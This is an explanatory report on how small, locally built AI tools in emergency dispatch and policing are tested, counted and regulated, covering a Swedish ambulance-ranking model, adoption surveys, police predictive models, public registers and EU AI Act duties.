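# Oversight of small, locally built AI systems in emergency services and public safety

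## What locally built public safety AI is and why checking it is hard

A locally built public safety system is an AI tool that people without a dedicated testing team build or adapt for one or a few agencies, largely using those agencies' own records. Ambulance services use such tools to rank patients, police forces to predict crime, child protection offices to score families for risk, and cities to answer questions from the public. Some are simple statistical models, while others run on the same general-purpose language models as ChatGPT. Large AI companies employ staff to test models before release, but county dispatch centres rarely do, and often no outside body tests the systems for them.

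Two dispatch centres in central Sweden, in Uppsala and Västmanland, have tried a tool of this sort to help decide which of two waiting patients should get the only free ambulance. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The developers used several years of past calls. During each call, a dispatch nurse works through a set of questions on a computer and types notes, and ambulance and hospital records later show what happened to the patient. The developers turned each call into 2,367 variables: 1,432 for words and word pairs in the notes, 861 for particular answers to particular questions, and the rest for the type of call, its time, and the patient's age, gender and location. They then trained a model by gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors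 the earlier ones left.

The model estimates the probability of four events: the crew finds something abnormal in its first assessment, the crew drives to hospital with lights and sirens, the crew carries out interventions such as giving drugs or oxygen, and the patient enters a hospital ward within 72 hours or dies within 30 days. The patient's score is a weighted sum of the four probabilities, in the ratio 4:2:1:1. The dispatcher ticks the waiting patients on the screen and presses a button. A mark then appears beside the patient with the highest score, red if the model's confidence is high and orange if it is low. The dispatcher confers with the nurses who took the calls and sends the ambulance to the patient they judge to need it most. The tool is therefore decision support, meaning that it advises a person who is free to ignore it.

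The dispatcher wants to know who needs the ambulance first, and the four events only approximate that. Some of them record what staff chose to do, so if a crew turns on the siren out of caution, that patient counts as urgent in the training data. Spangler and colleagues concede that nobody can assume the events capture need perfectly. The score also uses word counts, which depend on how nurses in two Swedish regions write their notes, so a change in the nurses' habits could make the score less reliable even if the code stayed the same.

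### Four origins

Tools reach an agency by four routes. The agency's own analysts may build them in-house, as the data lab of West Midlands Police in England does with predictive models. A university or contractor may build the tool for the agency, in which case it counts as "built with a partner". The Swedish tool was built this way, as was a training simulator that Vanderbilt University researchers made with Nashville's 911 centre. *Empowering 9-1-1 Calltaking Training with Generative AI* (Chen and Ma, 2026) describes how a language model plays the distressed caller while the software checks the trainee's questions against 1,651 protocol requirements. The simulator has no access to live calls.

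Instead of building its own tool, an agency may buy a vendor's product and adapt it locally. Sno911, the dispatch agency for Snohomish County near Seattle, launched Cora with the start-up Aurelian. Cora is an on-screen assistant that processes the conversation between caller and dispatcher as it happens. Axios' *What AI means for the future of policing* (2026) cites Cora as a case of an agency helping a firm shape its tool, so buying a product can be hard to distinguish from building one with a partner. A workable test is who can change the software, since usually only the vendor can change a bought product.

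Finally, ordinary staff may build a tool from a general-purpose model. More than 1,000 employees of San José, California, roughly 15% of the city's workforce, have finished a course on building such tools, according to Route Fifty's *A ‘bottom-up’ and ‘in-house’ approach to AI workforce training gains traction* (2026). StateScoop's *How San José trained 1,000 city employees to build their own AI* mentions one tool from the course that automatically checks that emergency vehicles carry their equipment before they go out.

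Who builds a tool determines who tests it and who is accountable for it. In-house analysts tend to check their own work, and the agency alone is accountable for the result. A university partner brings research methods and a wish to publish, but its grant may end while the tool is still in use. A vendor may have tested its product in places with different callers and never shown the buyer the results. The European Emergency Number Association (EENA) ran trials with call centres and AI companies, and its *AI Special Project Final Report* concluded that the tools need training on the centres' own data. A vendor's general test results are therefore not enough to establish how well its product will work in a given county.

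Staff-made tools may get no testing beyond their maker's own use. San José's employees work on approved platforms and city-managed accounts, so in most cases they don't need a separate review, according to StateScoop. This is a sensible way to control where data go, but it doesn't show whether the equipment checker misses things.

### From caller to crew

Emergency calls go to 911 in the United States and to 112 in the European Union. CRESA's *What Happens When You Call 911* describes the process at the 911 centre for Clark County, Washington, which handles about 1,200 calls a day. The call-taker first asks where the emergency is, because location technology can fail. For example, a call from near the Columbia River may connect through a tower in Portland and reach the wrong centre. The call-taker then asks structured questions. For medical calls, these come from the Medical Priority Dispatch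 System, a widely used script, and the answers help set a priority. A dispatcher uses that priority to assign crews, often while the call-taker is still giving the caller instructions for CPR or childbirth.

In other centres, the same person may take calls and dispatch responders (Vera Institute of Justice, 2021). In the two Swedish centres, two or three nurses answer calls and one dispatcher sends the ambulances. Nordic and some other European services also use "criteria-based" dispatch, in which call-takers rely on their experience to conduct the interview, whereas the American system gives them scripted questions. These differences affect testing because a model that has learned from scripted answers may get little information it can use in a centre where each nurse asks questions in her own way.

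AI can be used at almost every link. *Transcribing* and *translating* come early. EENA's *AI Special Project* lists ten European pilots of vendors' products, for uses that include transcription, translation, triage and noise cancellation. Carey (2026) reported in *Survey* that American emergency communications staff want AI to start with transcription, translation and non-emergency calls. The Swedish tool is used for *ranking*. Cora is used for *alerting*, which means prompting someone who is already handling the call.

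*Diverting* moves some callers out of the queue. Westcomm Regional Dispatch in Massachusetts is introducing AI for non-emergency calls (Firehouse, *Massachusetts 9-1-1 Center to Begin Using AI for Non-Emergency Calls*, 2026). *Answering* goes furthest. In New Orleans, an automated system answers 911 calls only when staff are busy and the call comes from within 200 metres of a crash that someone has already reported (Poltorak, *911 gets an AI assist*, 2026). Anyone calling about something else goes to a human. Both systems appear to be vendors' products rather than the centres' own work.

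A call-taker who heard the caller can catch a bad transcript. If software wrongly diverts a call, there may be no such person.

### What "accurate" means

In this invented example, an emergency call centre uses a tool to flag calls that may be cardiac arrests. It runs the tool on 1,000 calls, 100 of which are cardiac arrests.

| | Cardiac arrest | Something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 90 | 180 |
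| Not flagged | 10 | 810 | 820 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Four measures come out of the table:

$$\text{Sensitivity} = \frac{\text{true cases flagged}}{\text{all true cases}} = \frac{90}{100} = 90\%$$

$$\text{Specificity} = \frac{\text{non-cases left unflagged}}{\text{all non-cases}} = \frac{810}{900} = 90\%$$

$$\text{Precision} = \frac{\text{true cases flagged}}{\text{everything flagged}} = \frac{90}{180} = 50\%$$

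$$\text{Base rate} = \frac{\text{all true cases}}{\text{all calls}} = \frac{100}{1000} = 10\%$$

Precision, which medical papers term positive predictive value, depends heavily on the base rate. Let only 10 of the 1,000 calls be cardiac arrests and leave the tool as it was. It now flags 9 of the 10, and also 99 of the 990 others. Precision is 9 in 108, or one in twelve, although sensitivity and specificity have not moved. In general, with sensitivity $s$, specificity $c$ and base rate $b$:

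$$\text{Precision} = \frac{s\,b}{s\,b + (1-c)(1-b)}$$

*The accuracy of medical dispatch* (Bohm and Kurland, 2018) cites a British study of cardiac arrest calls under NHS Pathways, a telephone triage system. Sensitivity was 75.9% and specificity 98.6%, but precision was only 26.8%. Together, these figures imply that fewer than one call in a hundred was a cardiac arrest. If a supplier quotes only the specificity, a dispatcher can't tell how often an alarm will be false.

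Most tools produce a score, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which the tool flags a case. A lower cut-off catches more true cases but raises more false alarms, so a sensitivity figure means little without the matching specificity. For a tool that compares two waiting patients, a more natural measure is how often it picks the sicker one, compared with random choice.

The records an agency uses to compute these measures matter as much as the formulas. *Retrospective validation* tests a model on past records whose outcomes the agency already knows. It is inexpensive, but it does not show what staff will do with the output. In a *silent trial*, the tool runs on live cases while staff cannot see its output, which testers later compare with what happened. *STEP* (2026), a paper on pathology software, adds that developers freeze the model before such a trial, and that the trial can expose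 failures that past records hide, such as data arriving too late to be useful. It cites a review that found 75 silent evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries.

*Drift* is a change in a model's accuracy over time caused by changes in the people, records or practices it encounters. In *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) list factors that can change a model's performance after development, including the mix of patients, how staff capture data, local information systems and clinicians' behaviour. The Swedish project may have encountered drift. A monitoring committee tracked how well the scores matched patients' later condition and saw a risk of decay early on, and the team retrained the model on newer data.

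### The governance gap as four claims

People who say that nobody oversees these systems may mean any of four things, and each claim needs its own evidence. For example, an agency can publish full details of a tool it never tested, or carefully test a tool that the public has never heard of.

1. *Nobody outside knows the system exists.* Seattle's fire department used AI to analyse medical 911 calls for more than two years without public disclosure, according to EMS1's *Report finds Seattle 911 EMS calls monitored by AI without public disclosure* (2026). That tool was bought and fitted locally. With tools that staff assemble, even the agency's managers may not know. Jonathan Lewin, a deputy chief in the University of Chicago's police department, told a conference session in August 2026 that officers and call-takers are probably using public chatbots already, sometimes without authorisation.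 APCO International's *The Wizard & I* (2026) records that Lewin then built working dashboards and crime maps by typing prompts, and warned that the results need repeated checking because models can fabricate data. Lewin's remark about staff use is an informed guess; Seattle is a documented case, but a single one.

2. *No rule requires a test before use.* The attorney Don Zoufal told the same session that US federal law does not generally control how state and local agencies use AI, and that state legislation is growing faster than federal rules. The claim may therefore hold in one state and fail in the next, and a rule that requires a policy or a public notice is still not a rule that requires a test.

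3. *The agency lacks the staff or the case numbers to test.* Many American 911 centres are short of more than a quarter of their staff, and supervisors manually review fewer than 10% of calls, Chen and Ma report. Those are the people who would have to judge a tool's output. Numbers are a separate obstacle. To measure a sensitivity of about 80% to within ten percentage points either way, a tester needs some 60 true cases ($1.96^2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 / 0.1^2 \approx 61$). A centre that sees 20 a year would need three years, and in that time its staff and records will change. Even with university researchers in charge, the Swedish trial recruited for nearly four years and ended with 1,245 usable comparisons, against the 1,500 its design called for.

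4. *Nobody has the duty to stop it.* The committee that watched the Swedish model existed because a trial did. Once a tool is in ordinary use, somebody has to hold both the figures and the authority to switch it off. El Arab and colleagues found only 18 studies or reports on what happens to clinical AI after development, and in them monitoring led to action more readily where it was tied to a set way of correcting faults. Hospitals have more practice at this than dispatch centres or police forces, which makes the small number discouraging.

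### The case that the worry is overstated

Many of these tools are simple and narrow, and trained people supervise them. The New Orleans system handles calls about one crash at a time. Nashville's simulator is never used with live callers. The Swedish score applied only to patients whom a nurse had already placed in a low-priority group, and a dispatcher could overrule it. Requiring a laboratory's testing regime for an equipment checklist would probably mean that nobody builds the checklist. Narrow scope limits the harm a fault can do. Supervision is a weaker assurance because it works only if people disagree with the tool when it is wrong, and whether they do should be measured.

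Agencies also rarely tested the practice these tools replace. Bohm and Kurland found 18 studies of how accurately existing dispatch systems sort calls, only one of them prospective, and rated the overall quality of the evidence as low to very low. Newer results for current practice are also weak. In *EMCC dispatch priority for trauma patients in Norway*, which covers 3,633 patients, human-assigned priority had a sensitivity of 85%, a specificity of 11% and a precision of 38%. The patients came from a trauma registry, which presumably leaves out many of the minor injuries that are easiest to rank low, so specificity across all calls may be higher. Swedish dispatchers working without the score picked the sicker patient in 62.5% of cases (ties counted as correct), compared with 55.7% for random choice.

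Some of this evidence is disputed. In *Performance measures of the medical priority dispatch system*, Nicoletta and colleagues (2025) found that over-triage (an urgent response to someone who turns out not to need one) exceeded 90% for falls, back pain, abdominal pain and psychiatric problems. The protocol's stewards, Scott, Clawson and colleagues (2025), object in *Lumping disparate emergency dispatch priority levels together creates an assumption error* that the study counted three different priority levels as "urgent". They have an interest in the protocol's reputation, but their objection is fair, because the over-triage rate depends on which priority levels the analyst counts as urgent. The rate for any AI tool that takes over the job will depend on the same choice.

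A new tool can more easily improve on a poor existing system, but nobody knows whether it does until someone tests both. *A comparison of two emergency medical dispatch protocols with respect to accuracy* tested two paper-style protocols in Sweden, neither of them AI, with 53 call-takers and actors who played patients from scripts based on real calls. The existing protocol gave the right priority in 54% of calls and the new one in 48%. For the most urgent patients, sensitivity was 82.6% with the existing protocol and 54.0% with the new one. On these figures, a service that had switched because nobody had tested the old protocol either would have gone from under-prioritising about one in six of its most urgent patients to under-prioritising nearly half.

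## How much is in use: surveys, public registers and disclosures

Nobody seems to keep a complete count of the AI tools that emergency services and police forces use. Published estimates come from surveys, government registers, and answers to freedom of information requests, which let the public ask an agency for its records. Surveys cover the most agencies but give little detail about each tool, whereas a good answer from a single police force can describe every predictive model it uses.

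### The 2026 surveys

The newest American figure comes from a December 2026 survey of 740 emergency communications professionals. Carey reported that 42% of 911 centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI. A centre that transcribes every call with AI therefore counts the same as one where a manager is still comparing products. The respondents were individuals, but the 42% is a share of centres, so the result also depends on how many people replied from each centre. People interested in AI may have been more likely to reply.

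A day later, SecurityInfoWatch's *Survey Finds Two-Thirds of 911 Centers Are Using or Exploring AI* (2026) gave a much higher figure. It came from research by APCO International, an association for emergency communications staff, and RapidSOS, which sells software to 911 centres. Both articles name transcription, non-emergency calls and translation as the priorities, so they probably describe the same survey. If so, changing "using, piloting or evaluating" to "using or exploring" raised the headline figure by about 25 percentage points. By comparison, a random sample of 740 would have a sampling error of under four points.

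Neither headline distinguishes tools that a centre built from tools it bought. Vendors already sell products for all three priority uses, so most of the tools adopted were probably bought, with some adapted locally.

Vendors ran or helped run several of these surveys. NENA's *Third Annual "Pulse of 9-1-1" Report Now Available* (2025) describes a joint project between NENA, another 911 association, and Carbyne, which sells a call-handling platform. PowerDMS's *New report finds public safety agencies are adopting AI* draws on responses from 1,975 people in policing, corrections, emergency communications, fire and ambulance services, and warns that agencies lack AI policies and training. PowerDMS sells software for managing both. APCO International also has commercial ties, and is putting its call-taking protocols into a product from the firm GovWorx, according to its *Artificial Intelligence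 in Emergency Communications*. These organisations benefit if 911 managers believe that their peers are already adopting AI or are unprepared for it, though that doesn't make the survey answers false.

One set of figures for police comes from a much smaller group. *The AI Adoption Strategy Gap in Policing* (2026), from the American research body the National Policing Institute, describes a roundtable in San Francisco in April 2026 that Microsoft hosted and helped pay for. The institute invited police chiefs, sheriffs, crime analysts and technology staff from 13 agencies, most of them on the West Coast. The paper reports that 83% of the agencies had formally deployed at least one AI tool, 61% had a person or committee in charge of AI governance, and 44% had given no AI training.

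Those percentages cannot be shares of 13 agencies. Eleven out of 13 is 85% and ten is 77%, so no whole number of agencies gives 83%. The smallest group that fits all three figures is 18, with 15, 11 and 8 giving the relevant answers. The institute may therefore have counted people rather than agencies, in which case an agency that sent three people counted three times. Either way, the respondents had all accepted an invitation to spend a day discussing AI. The 44% is still informative, because one would expect agencies this interested in AI to have trained somebody.

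The roundtable's numbers do not separate built tools from bought ones either, although participants talked about both. The institute also cites Microsoft figures showing that 57% of public sector agencies worldwide are running several AI trials, but only 12% have moved them into regular use. If 911 centres are similar, a good part of the 42% may be trials that are never used on live calls.

### What one request revealed

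In December 2025, West Midlands Police, which covers Birmingham and the surrounding area, answered a freedom of information request about predictive analytics and AI profiling. The force listed four machine learning models in current use, all built in-house by its Data Analytics Lab.

| Model | What it predicts | Area | Period | Decision it feeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knife crime | Relative likelihood of knife crime causing injury and affecting young people | Squares of 1 km² | A coming four-week period | Patrols and resourcing by the force's Guardian project team |
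| Vehicle theft | Relative probability of theft, covering eight types of vehicle | Areas of 0.75 km² | The coming month | Deployment of officers |
| Seasonality planner | Whether each of 26 crime types is likely to get better or worse | Each local policing area and the whole force | Each of the next 12 months | Not stated |
| Stalking and harassment | Probability that someone who has stalked or harassed will go on to commit a high-harm crime | Individual people | Not stated | Not stated |

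The force also uses a version of the last model to estimate the probability that victims will suffer a high-harm crime, so one could fairly count five models.

The entries on places are detailed enough to show what the tools do. The force's territory covers roughly 900 square kilometres, so the knife crime model sorts about 900 squares into categories. From these categories, the Guardian team can see which squares are worse than others, but not how likely an injury is in any of them. A square in the top category may well have no stabbing in the next four weeks. Anyone judging the model would want to know what share of later injuries fell in the top squares, and whether a simple map of last year's injuries would have predicted them as well.

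The force gave the least detail about the stalking model, which probably has the highest stakes. An error in the vehicle theft model sends a patrol to a quiet street for an evening, but an error in the stalking model could bring police attention to someone who was never going to be violent, or leave a victim without protection. How serious these errors are depends on what officers do with the score, which the force's answer doesn't cover. A score that only prompts a detective to reread a file matters much less than one that decides who gets a visit.

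The answer contains no accuracy figures, but that is weak evidence about whether the lab tested its models, because the requester had not asked for error rates. The request asked for each project's name, department, outside collaborators, purpose, status and funding. For reports and project summaries, the force referred the requester to its ethics panel's published papers. The request also covered tools in trial or development at any point in 2025, while the list covers only models "currently" in use for predictions. It would therefore omit a model that the force had dropped in the summer, or an AI product that summarises documents.

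Despite these gaps, the list is more useful to researchers than either American survey. It separates predictions about places from predictions about people, gives the origin of every model, and names a team that researchers could ask for results.

### Registers

A freedom of information request happens only if somebody thinks to make it. Public registers list AI systems without anyone having to ask, but their coverage of local public safety tools depends on which agencies have to file.

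The Dutch government opened a national Algorithm Register in December 2022. Public bodies at every level, including ministries and municipalities, can file entries, but they had no general legal duty to do so when it opened. If a local body had no entries, it might have used no algorithms or it might not have filed any. Entries cover details such as the algorithm's purpose, its legal basis, the data, the role of human staff and how the agency manages risks, but an agency can provide all of these without reporting any error rates.

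The United Kingdom's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a common template that public bodies complete and publish. In 2024 the government made it compulsory for central departments, and then for national agencies that deal directly with the public. It remained optional for local police forces and ambulance trusts. Some forces filed voluntarily, including Hampshire and Thames Valley Police, which published a record for a tool that assesses risk in domestic abuse cases. The British template includes a field for the model's performance, which makes it more useful than the Dutch one to readers interested in testing. However, the agency chooses which measures to report and usually reports on itself.

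City registers have a different limit, which is that a city can list only the systems it runs. Amsterdam and Helsinki both opened registers voluntarily in September 2020, with entries describing each system's data, human oversight and risks. However, the Netherlands and Finland both have national police forces, Dutch ambulance services are regional, and a national agency answers Finland's emergency calls. As a result, neither register covers crime prediction or the ranking of ambulance calls. A register in an American city that runs its own police force and 911 centre could cover much more, provided the city did not exempt them.

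The UK is also planning a register for police alone. In June 2026 the government launched PoliceAI, a national centre that the College of Policing hosts, with £75 million over three years. According to the National Policing Institute, the centre will publish a list of the AI tools in use across policing, and all AI models will undergo independent tests for accuracy and bias before deployment. That would cover all 43 forces in England and Wales, and the institute knows of nothing similar in American policing. Much depends on how the centre treats models that forces built themselves and already use. A rule about testing "before deployment" could easily pass over the West Midlands knife crime model, which is already informing patrols. (The EU AI Act sets up a further database, for high-risk systems.)

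All of these registers work best for tools that have a name, a budget and a manager. A tool that one employee made in an afternoon may have none of these.

### Tools that staff make themselves

San José trains city employees to design AI assistants for their own departments, because its technology staff do not know the details of everyone's work. According to Governing, the first group started in September 2024 and met for one hour a week for ten weeks, learning how language models work before designing their assistants. About 50 people had finished the course when Governing wrote about it, and the city hoped to train about 15% of its workforce by the end of 2026. The city has roughly reached that target, by Route Fifty's later count.

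Stephen Liang, a data analyst in the first group, worked on 311 requests, which residents use to report non-emergency problems such as missed rubbish collections. When residents cannot find the right category, they type their complaint into a box, and the city may receive tens of thousands of these complaints. Liang first tried to build a chatbot to analyse every 311 request, but the data were not detailed enough for useful results. He then limited it to the typed complaints. It now looks for recurring themes in them and has identified water problems and garbage service. Liang conservatively estimates that this work took about 500 hours a year by hand.

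Another employee built an assistant to process purchasing receipts. It worked up to a certain number of pages, but beyond that its output included made-up purchases. The employee found this limit by using the tool. The city's digital privacy officer, Albert Gehami, advises staff to treat AI as "an overactive intern" whose work needs checking.

That advice works better for receipts than for complaints. A careful employee can catch an invented purchase by checking the paper receipts. A theme that Liang's assistant misses is harder to catch, because the assistant was built to avoid reading all the complaints. Somebody would have to read a random few hundred and compare the themes. Similarly, in an emergency service, a dispatcher can check a summary of one call against the recording, but a tool that searches a year of calls for signs of a failing radio system could overlook the problem without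 anyone noticing.

Few documented cases of staff-made tools come from inside emergency services. One is San José's checker for equipment on emergency vehicles. The National Policing Institute describes another at the San Diego County Sheriff's Office, where a deputy used AI to help write an interview transcription program over two weekends. The office now uses the program and expects it to cost less than $100,000 a year. An intern there also built a licence plate reader that runs on hardware already in patrol vehicles. This is closer to a tool "built in-house" than to an assistant put together by ordinary staff.

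San Diego is an unusual place to find amateur software because a deputy there can ask for help that few small agencies could offer. The office hired an AI engineer around 2019, worked with a data science institute at the local university, and now has a technology team of about 80 people. Even so, the institute reports the programs' build times and costs but no error rates. Comparing those costs with vendors' prices does not measure the risk of mistakes. A plate reader that confuses an 8 with a B could lead officers to stop the wrong driver, and a transcript that drops the word "not" could change what a suspect appears to have admitted.

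The small number of known cases may reflect incomplete records more than low use. At the San Francisco roundtable, several participants described finding AI already in use at their agencies without formal approval. One warned that officers and deputies "may not be using it with anybody's approval".

Some cities are writing rules for this kind of software. One American city's *AI Coding Governance Framework* covers applications with any AI-written code, including those made by "citizen developers" (employees outside the IT department). These employees must take training, involve IT from the planning stage, use approved tools and document how the application works. The code goes into a central repository, IT reviews it, and only IT administrators can deploy it. The city bars sensitive or restricted data, which would probably exclude patient details and much of what callers tell a 911 centre.

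This is much stricter than the approach StateScoop described in San José, where employees who keep to approved platforms mostly need no separate review. IT scans the application for security holes, tests it under heavy traffic, opens it in different browsers and arranges an accessibility audit. Later changes to the code may require new tests. The framework lists accuracy among its aims and tells employees to validate the code, but none of the IT tests checks whether the application's answers are correct. An equipment checker could pass them all and still fail to report that an ambulance has left without a defibrillator. To catch that fault, someone could remove items from a vehicle and see whether the checker flags them, which is much simpler than a penetration test.

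If staff can only launch applications through the repository, the city automatically has a list of them, a benefit the framework does not emphasize. Most agencies could not produce such a list. It would still omit cases where an employee pastes call notes into a public chatbot, because the employee does not need the repository to do that.

### Accuracy, harm and undeclared tools

Adoption figures are a poor guide to whether the tools work. An agency at the San Francisco roundtable examined the data behind a vendor's claims of success and found a fundamental flaw in the method. An adoption survey would count the deployment of such a tool the same as that of one that had passed a careful trial.

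These figures also don't measure harm. Suppose two 911 centres both report using AI transcription. In one, call-takers correct the transcript while they still remember the call. In the other, the software sends it straight to the ambulance crew. A wrong address is a nuisance in the first centre and could be fatal in the second, yet both centres give the same answer to the survey. A register entry that describes the role of staff is more informative, but it describes what the agency intends them to do, and busy staff may stop checking.

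Undeclared tools are the hardest to count, because surveys and registers both depend on someone in the agency who knows about the tool and is willing to report it. EMS1 reported on the Seattle fire department's undisclosed analysis of 911 calls, but the department at least knew about that system. A chief may not know that an officer is using a chatbot on a personal phone, and so could answer a survey honestly but incorrectly. The National Policing Institute advises agencies to begin by finding out what their staff already use, authorised or not. Staff who expect a reprimand have little reason to answer truthfully, so an agency that wants an accurate list may have to promise not to punish anyone for the tools they report.

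## What the law requires of an agency that builds its own system

Once an agency knows which AI tools its staff use, it has to work out which laws apply to them. The European Union has the most detailed rules. Its 2024 AI Act sets requirements for AI systems according to their intended use. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, often called the Digital Omnibus. The international law firm Osborne Clarke shows the Act's text with the changes marked in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

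A hypothetical city ambulance service in the EU has two analysts, who train a model on the city's past calls. The model ranks waiting patients, as the Swedish one does, and a dispatcher makes the final decision. The service does not sell or share the model.

### Provider, deployer or both

Under the Act, a *provider* develops an AI system or has someone else develop it, and then markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A *deployer* uses an AI system under its own authority. The definition of a provider includes public authorities and applies "whether for payment or free of charge". Putting a system into service means supplying it for first use to a deployer "or for own use". The ambulance service therefore becomes both a provider and a deployer on the day it starts using its model.

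A municipality that develops or commissions an assistant for its own internal use is a provider as well as a deployer, even though it has no customers. If it buys a product and uses it as sold, it is only a deployer. A city could argue that an unnamed internal tool is not in service "under its own name", but the argument looks weak, because an agency could then avoid the Act by leaving its in-house system unnamed. For many tools, being a provider makes little difference, because the heavy duties apply only to high-risk systems. A European city that built something like San José's tool for finding themes in residents' complaints would have few duties beyond supporting its staff's understanding of AI.

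An agency can also become the provider of a system it bought. Osborne Clarke's text lists three ways: putting its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or changing the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The third way matters most for tools that staff assemble. If the ambulance service licenses a general-purpose chatbot and sets it up to rank calls, the service takes on the provider's duties. The chatbot's maker must normally hand over technical information, unless it has clearly specified that customers may not turn the product into a high-risk system. In that case, the service could have to meet the provider's duties without that information. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would narrow this exception slightly, because a maker could not rely on a line in its terms of service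 if its marketing promoted the excluded use.

When an agency buys a product and adapts it locally, who counts as the provider depends largely on whether the vendor planned for local training. A modification is "substantial" if the vendor did not foresee it in its original assessment and it affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. A vendor whose assessment covered retraining on each customer's calls would remain the provider. If the agency's analysts retrain the model on their own initiative, the agency may become the provider instead. If a partner such as a university develops a model for the agency and the agency launches it under its own name, the agency is the provider.

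### Which emergency tools are high-risk

Point 5(d) of Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, covers AI that evaluates and classifies emergency calls, dispatches police, firefighters or ambulances, sets the priority for dispatching them, or triages emergency patients. The ambulance service's model sets dispatch priority, so it is on the list, even though the dispatcher can overrule it. According to the European Commission, human involvement does not affect whether a use is listed, and the Act requires such involvement for high-risk systems. An agency therefore cannot avoid the duties by describing its tool as decision support.

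The type of software does matter, because the Act applies only to systems that infer from their inputs how to produce an output. In a passage on voting advice, the European Commission gives a fixed questionnaire with fixed scoring as an example of software that would not qualify. A dispatch protocol with fixed rules would probably fall outside the Act for the same reason. Oddly, a service would then have to test a model it trained to do the protocol's job, but could switch to a new protocol without testing it, even one as inaccurate as the new protocol in the Swedish comparison with actors.

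The Commission's draft guidelines give examples for each entry in Annex III. The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines by 2 February 2026, but the draft came out on 19 May. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), by the compliance software firm Secure Privacy, reports that the consultation closed on 23 July and that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. An agency should look for that version before relying on any example in the draft. Neither version is binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national regulators will probably start from the Commission's reading.

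| Tool | Status in the May 2026 draft | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Software that rates the urgency of 112 calls and routes responders | High-risk | It classifies calls and sets priority |
| Assistant that listens to a call and warns the call-taker of signs of a life-threatening emergency | High-risk | It helps classify the call by severity |
| Software that finds life-threatening calls in the queue and alerts a human | High-risk | It sorts calls, even though a human acts on the alert |
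| Chatbot that judges the urgency of messages to an emergency mental health service | High-risk | It performs a first triage and could misclassify people |
| Wildfire system that triggers dispatch or clearly recommends where to send crews | High-risk | It has a decisive role in sending crews |
| Transcription of poor-quality calls, including relevant keywords | Not covered | It does not evaluate or classify the call |
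| Simulator for training first responders | Not covered | It handles no live calls |
| General forecasting of floods or fires | Not covered | It has no link to dispatch |
| Analysis of weather risks that helps a commander position crews in advance | Covered but exempt | It is preparatory, and people confirm the priorities |
| Display of where casualties are and their body temperature | Covered but exempt | It presents facts without ranking patients |

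Some of these distinctions are narrow. A transcription tool that picks out relevant keywords is not covered, while an assistant that detects keywords suggesting a medical emergency is high-risk. A product that transcribes the whole call and prints "not breathing" in red could plausibly fall into either category. The classification matters because these rules set no accuracy requirement for a transcription tool outside point 5(d), even if it sends a wrong address to the crew.

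The two wildfire examples are also similar. The European Commission treats recommendations on where to station crews as high-risk but exempts "preparatory intelligence" for the same decision, partly because a commander confirms it. This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's position that a provider cannot exempt a system simply by adding a human. None of the examples matches the New Orleans system, which answers calls from near a known crash. However, software that works out whether a caller is reporting the same crash seems to classify an emergency call, so a European centre would be unwise to assume that the list does not cover such a system.

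### The exemption for minor tasks

Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm. The system must do at least one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of finished human work, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing them, or prepare for an assessment that someone else makes. The provider itself judges whether the system qualifies.

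The ambulance model would probably not meet any of them. Under the European Commission's interpretation, scoring or ranking inputs is unlikely to count as a narrow procedural task. A recommendation about a specific case is more than preparation. The other two apply only after staff have made a decision, and the model ranks patients before staff finish the dispatch decision.

The exemption also never applies to *profiling*, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health or behaviour. A model that makes the same predictions as the Swedish one would almost certainly count as profiling, because it evaluates each patient's health. A service that still believed its tool was exempt would have to write down its reasons before launch, register the tool, and show the reasons to a regulator on request.

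### The provider's duties

Article 9 contains the Act's main testing requirement. The provider must identify the foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, and reduce them. It must then test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" before putting it into service. For example, the ambulance service might decide in advance that the model must place at least 95% of critically ill patients in the top group, and then measure whether it does.

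Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but the Act doesn't set a minimum or specify how to measure it. If the service chose a threshold of 70%, it would have to justify that figure in its documents, but nobody would have to approve it before launch. These articles also don't require the service to compare the model with dispatchers working alone, which is the comparison that would matter most to a patient.

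Running a silent trial on live calls may be legally difficult. The Act's separate rules for testing high-risk systems "in real-world conditions" require informed consent from the people who take part. Only law enforcement is exempt when asking for consent would prevent the test. An ambulance service cannot ask someone with a suspected stroke to read a consent form. It could argue that callers are not taking part if the trial cannot affect their care. That seems a sensible reading, but the wording in Osborne Clarke's text does not settle it. It would be a pity if the rule pushed services towards testing only on past records.

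The data rules are easier for local builders to meet. Under Article 10, training and test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and the provider must look for biases that could harm people or lead to unlawful discrimination. The data must also reflect the place where the system will operate. The Act presumes that a system meets this last requirement if its provider trained and tested it on data from that setting, as the ambulance service did. The presumption does not cover bias. Records of a city's past calls may reflect the city accurately and still show, for example, a pattern of giving lower priority to callers who need an interpreter.

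The service must also write technical documentation and keep it for ten years. It covers the design choices, the origin of the data, the reasons for choosing the accuracy measures, the model's accuracy for particular groups of people, and test reports signed and dated by the responsible staff. An outsider who obtained this file could learn far more from it than from the West Midlands list of models. The instructions for use must state how accurate the model is and what might make it less accurate, so dispatchers should at least have a written accuracy figure.

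The system must also record events automatically, and the service must keep those logs for at least six months. Dispatchers must be able to understand the model's limits, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it. The design must help them stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's suggestions. The model should withstand faults and attempts at tampering.

For a team of two analysts, the quality management system required by Article 17 could be the heaviest duty. It consists of written procedures for design, testing, data, later changes, incident reports and contact with regulators, and a statement of who is responsible for what. The Act allows a smaller organisation to do this on a smaller scale, but the organisation must still meet the required level of protection.

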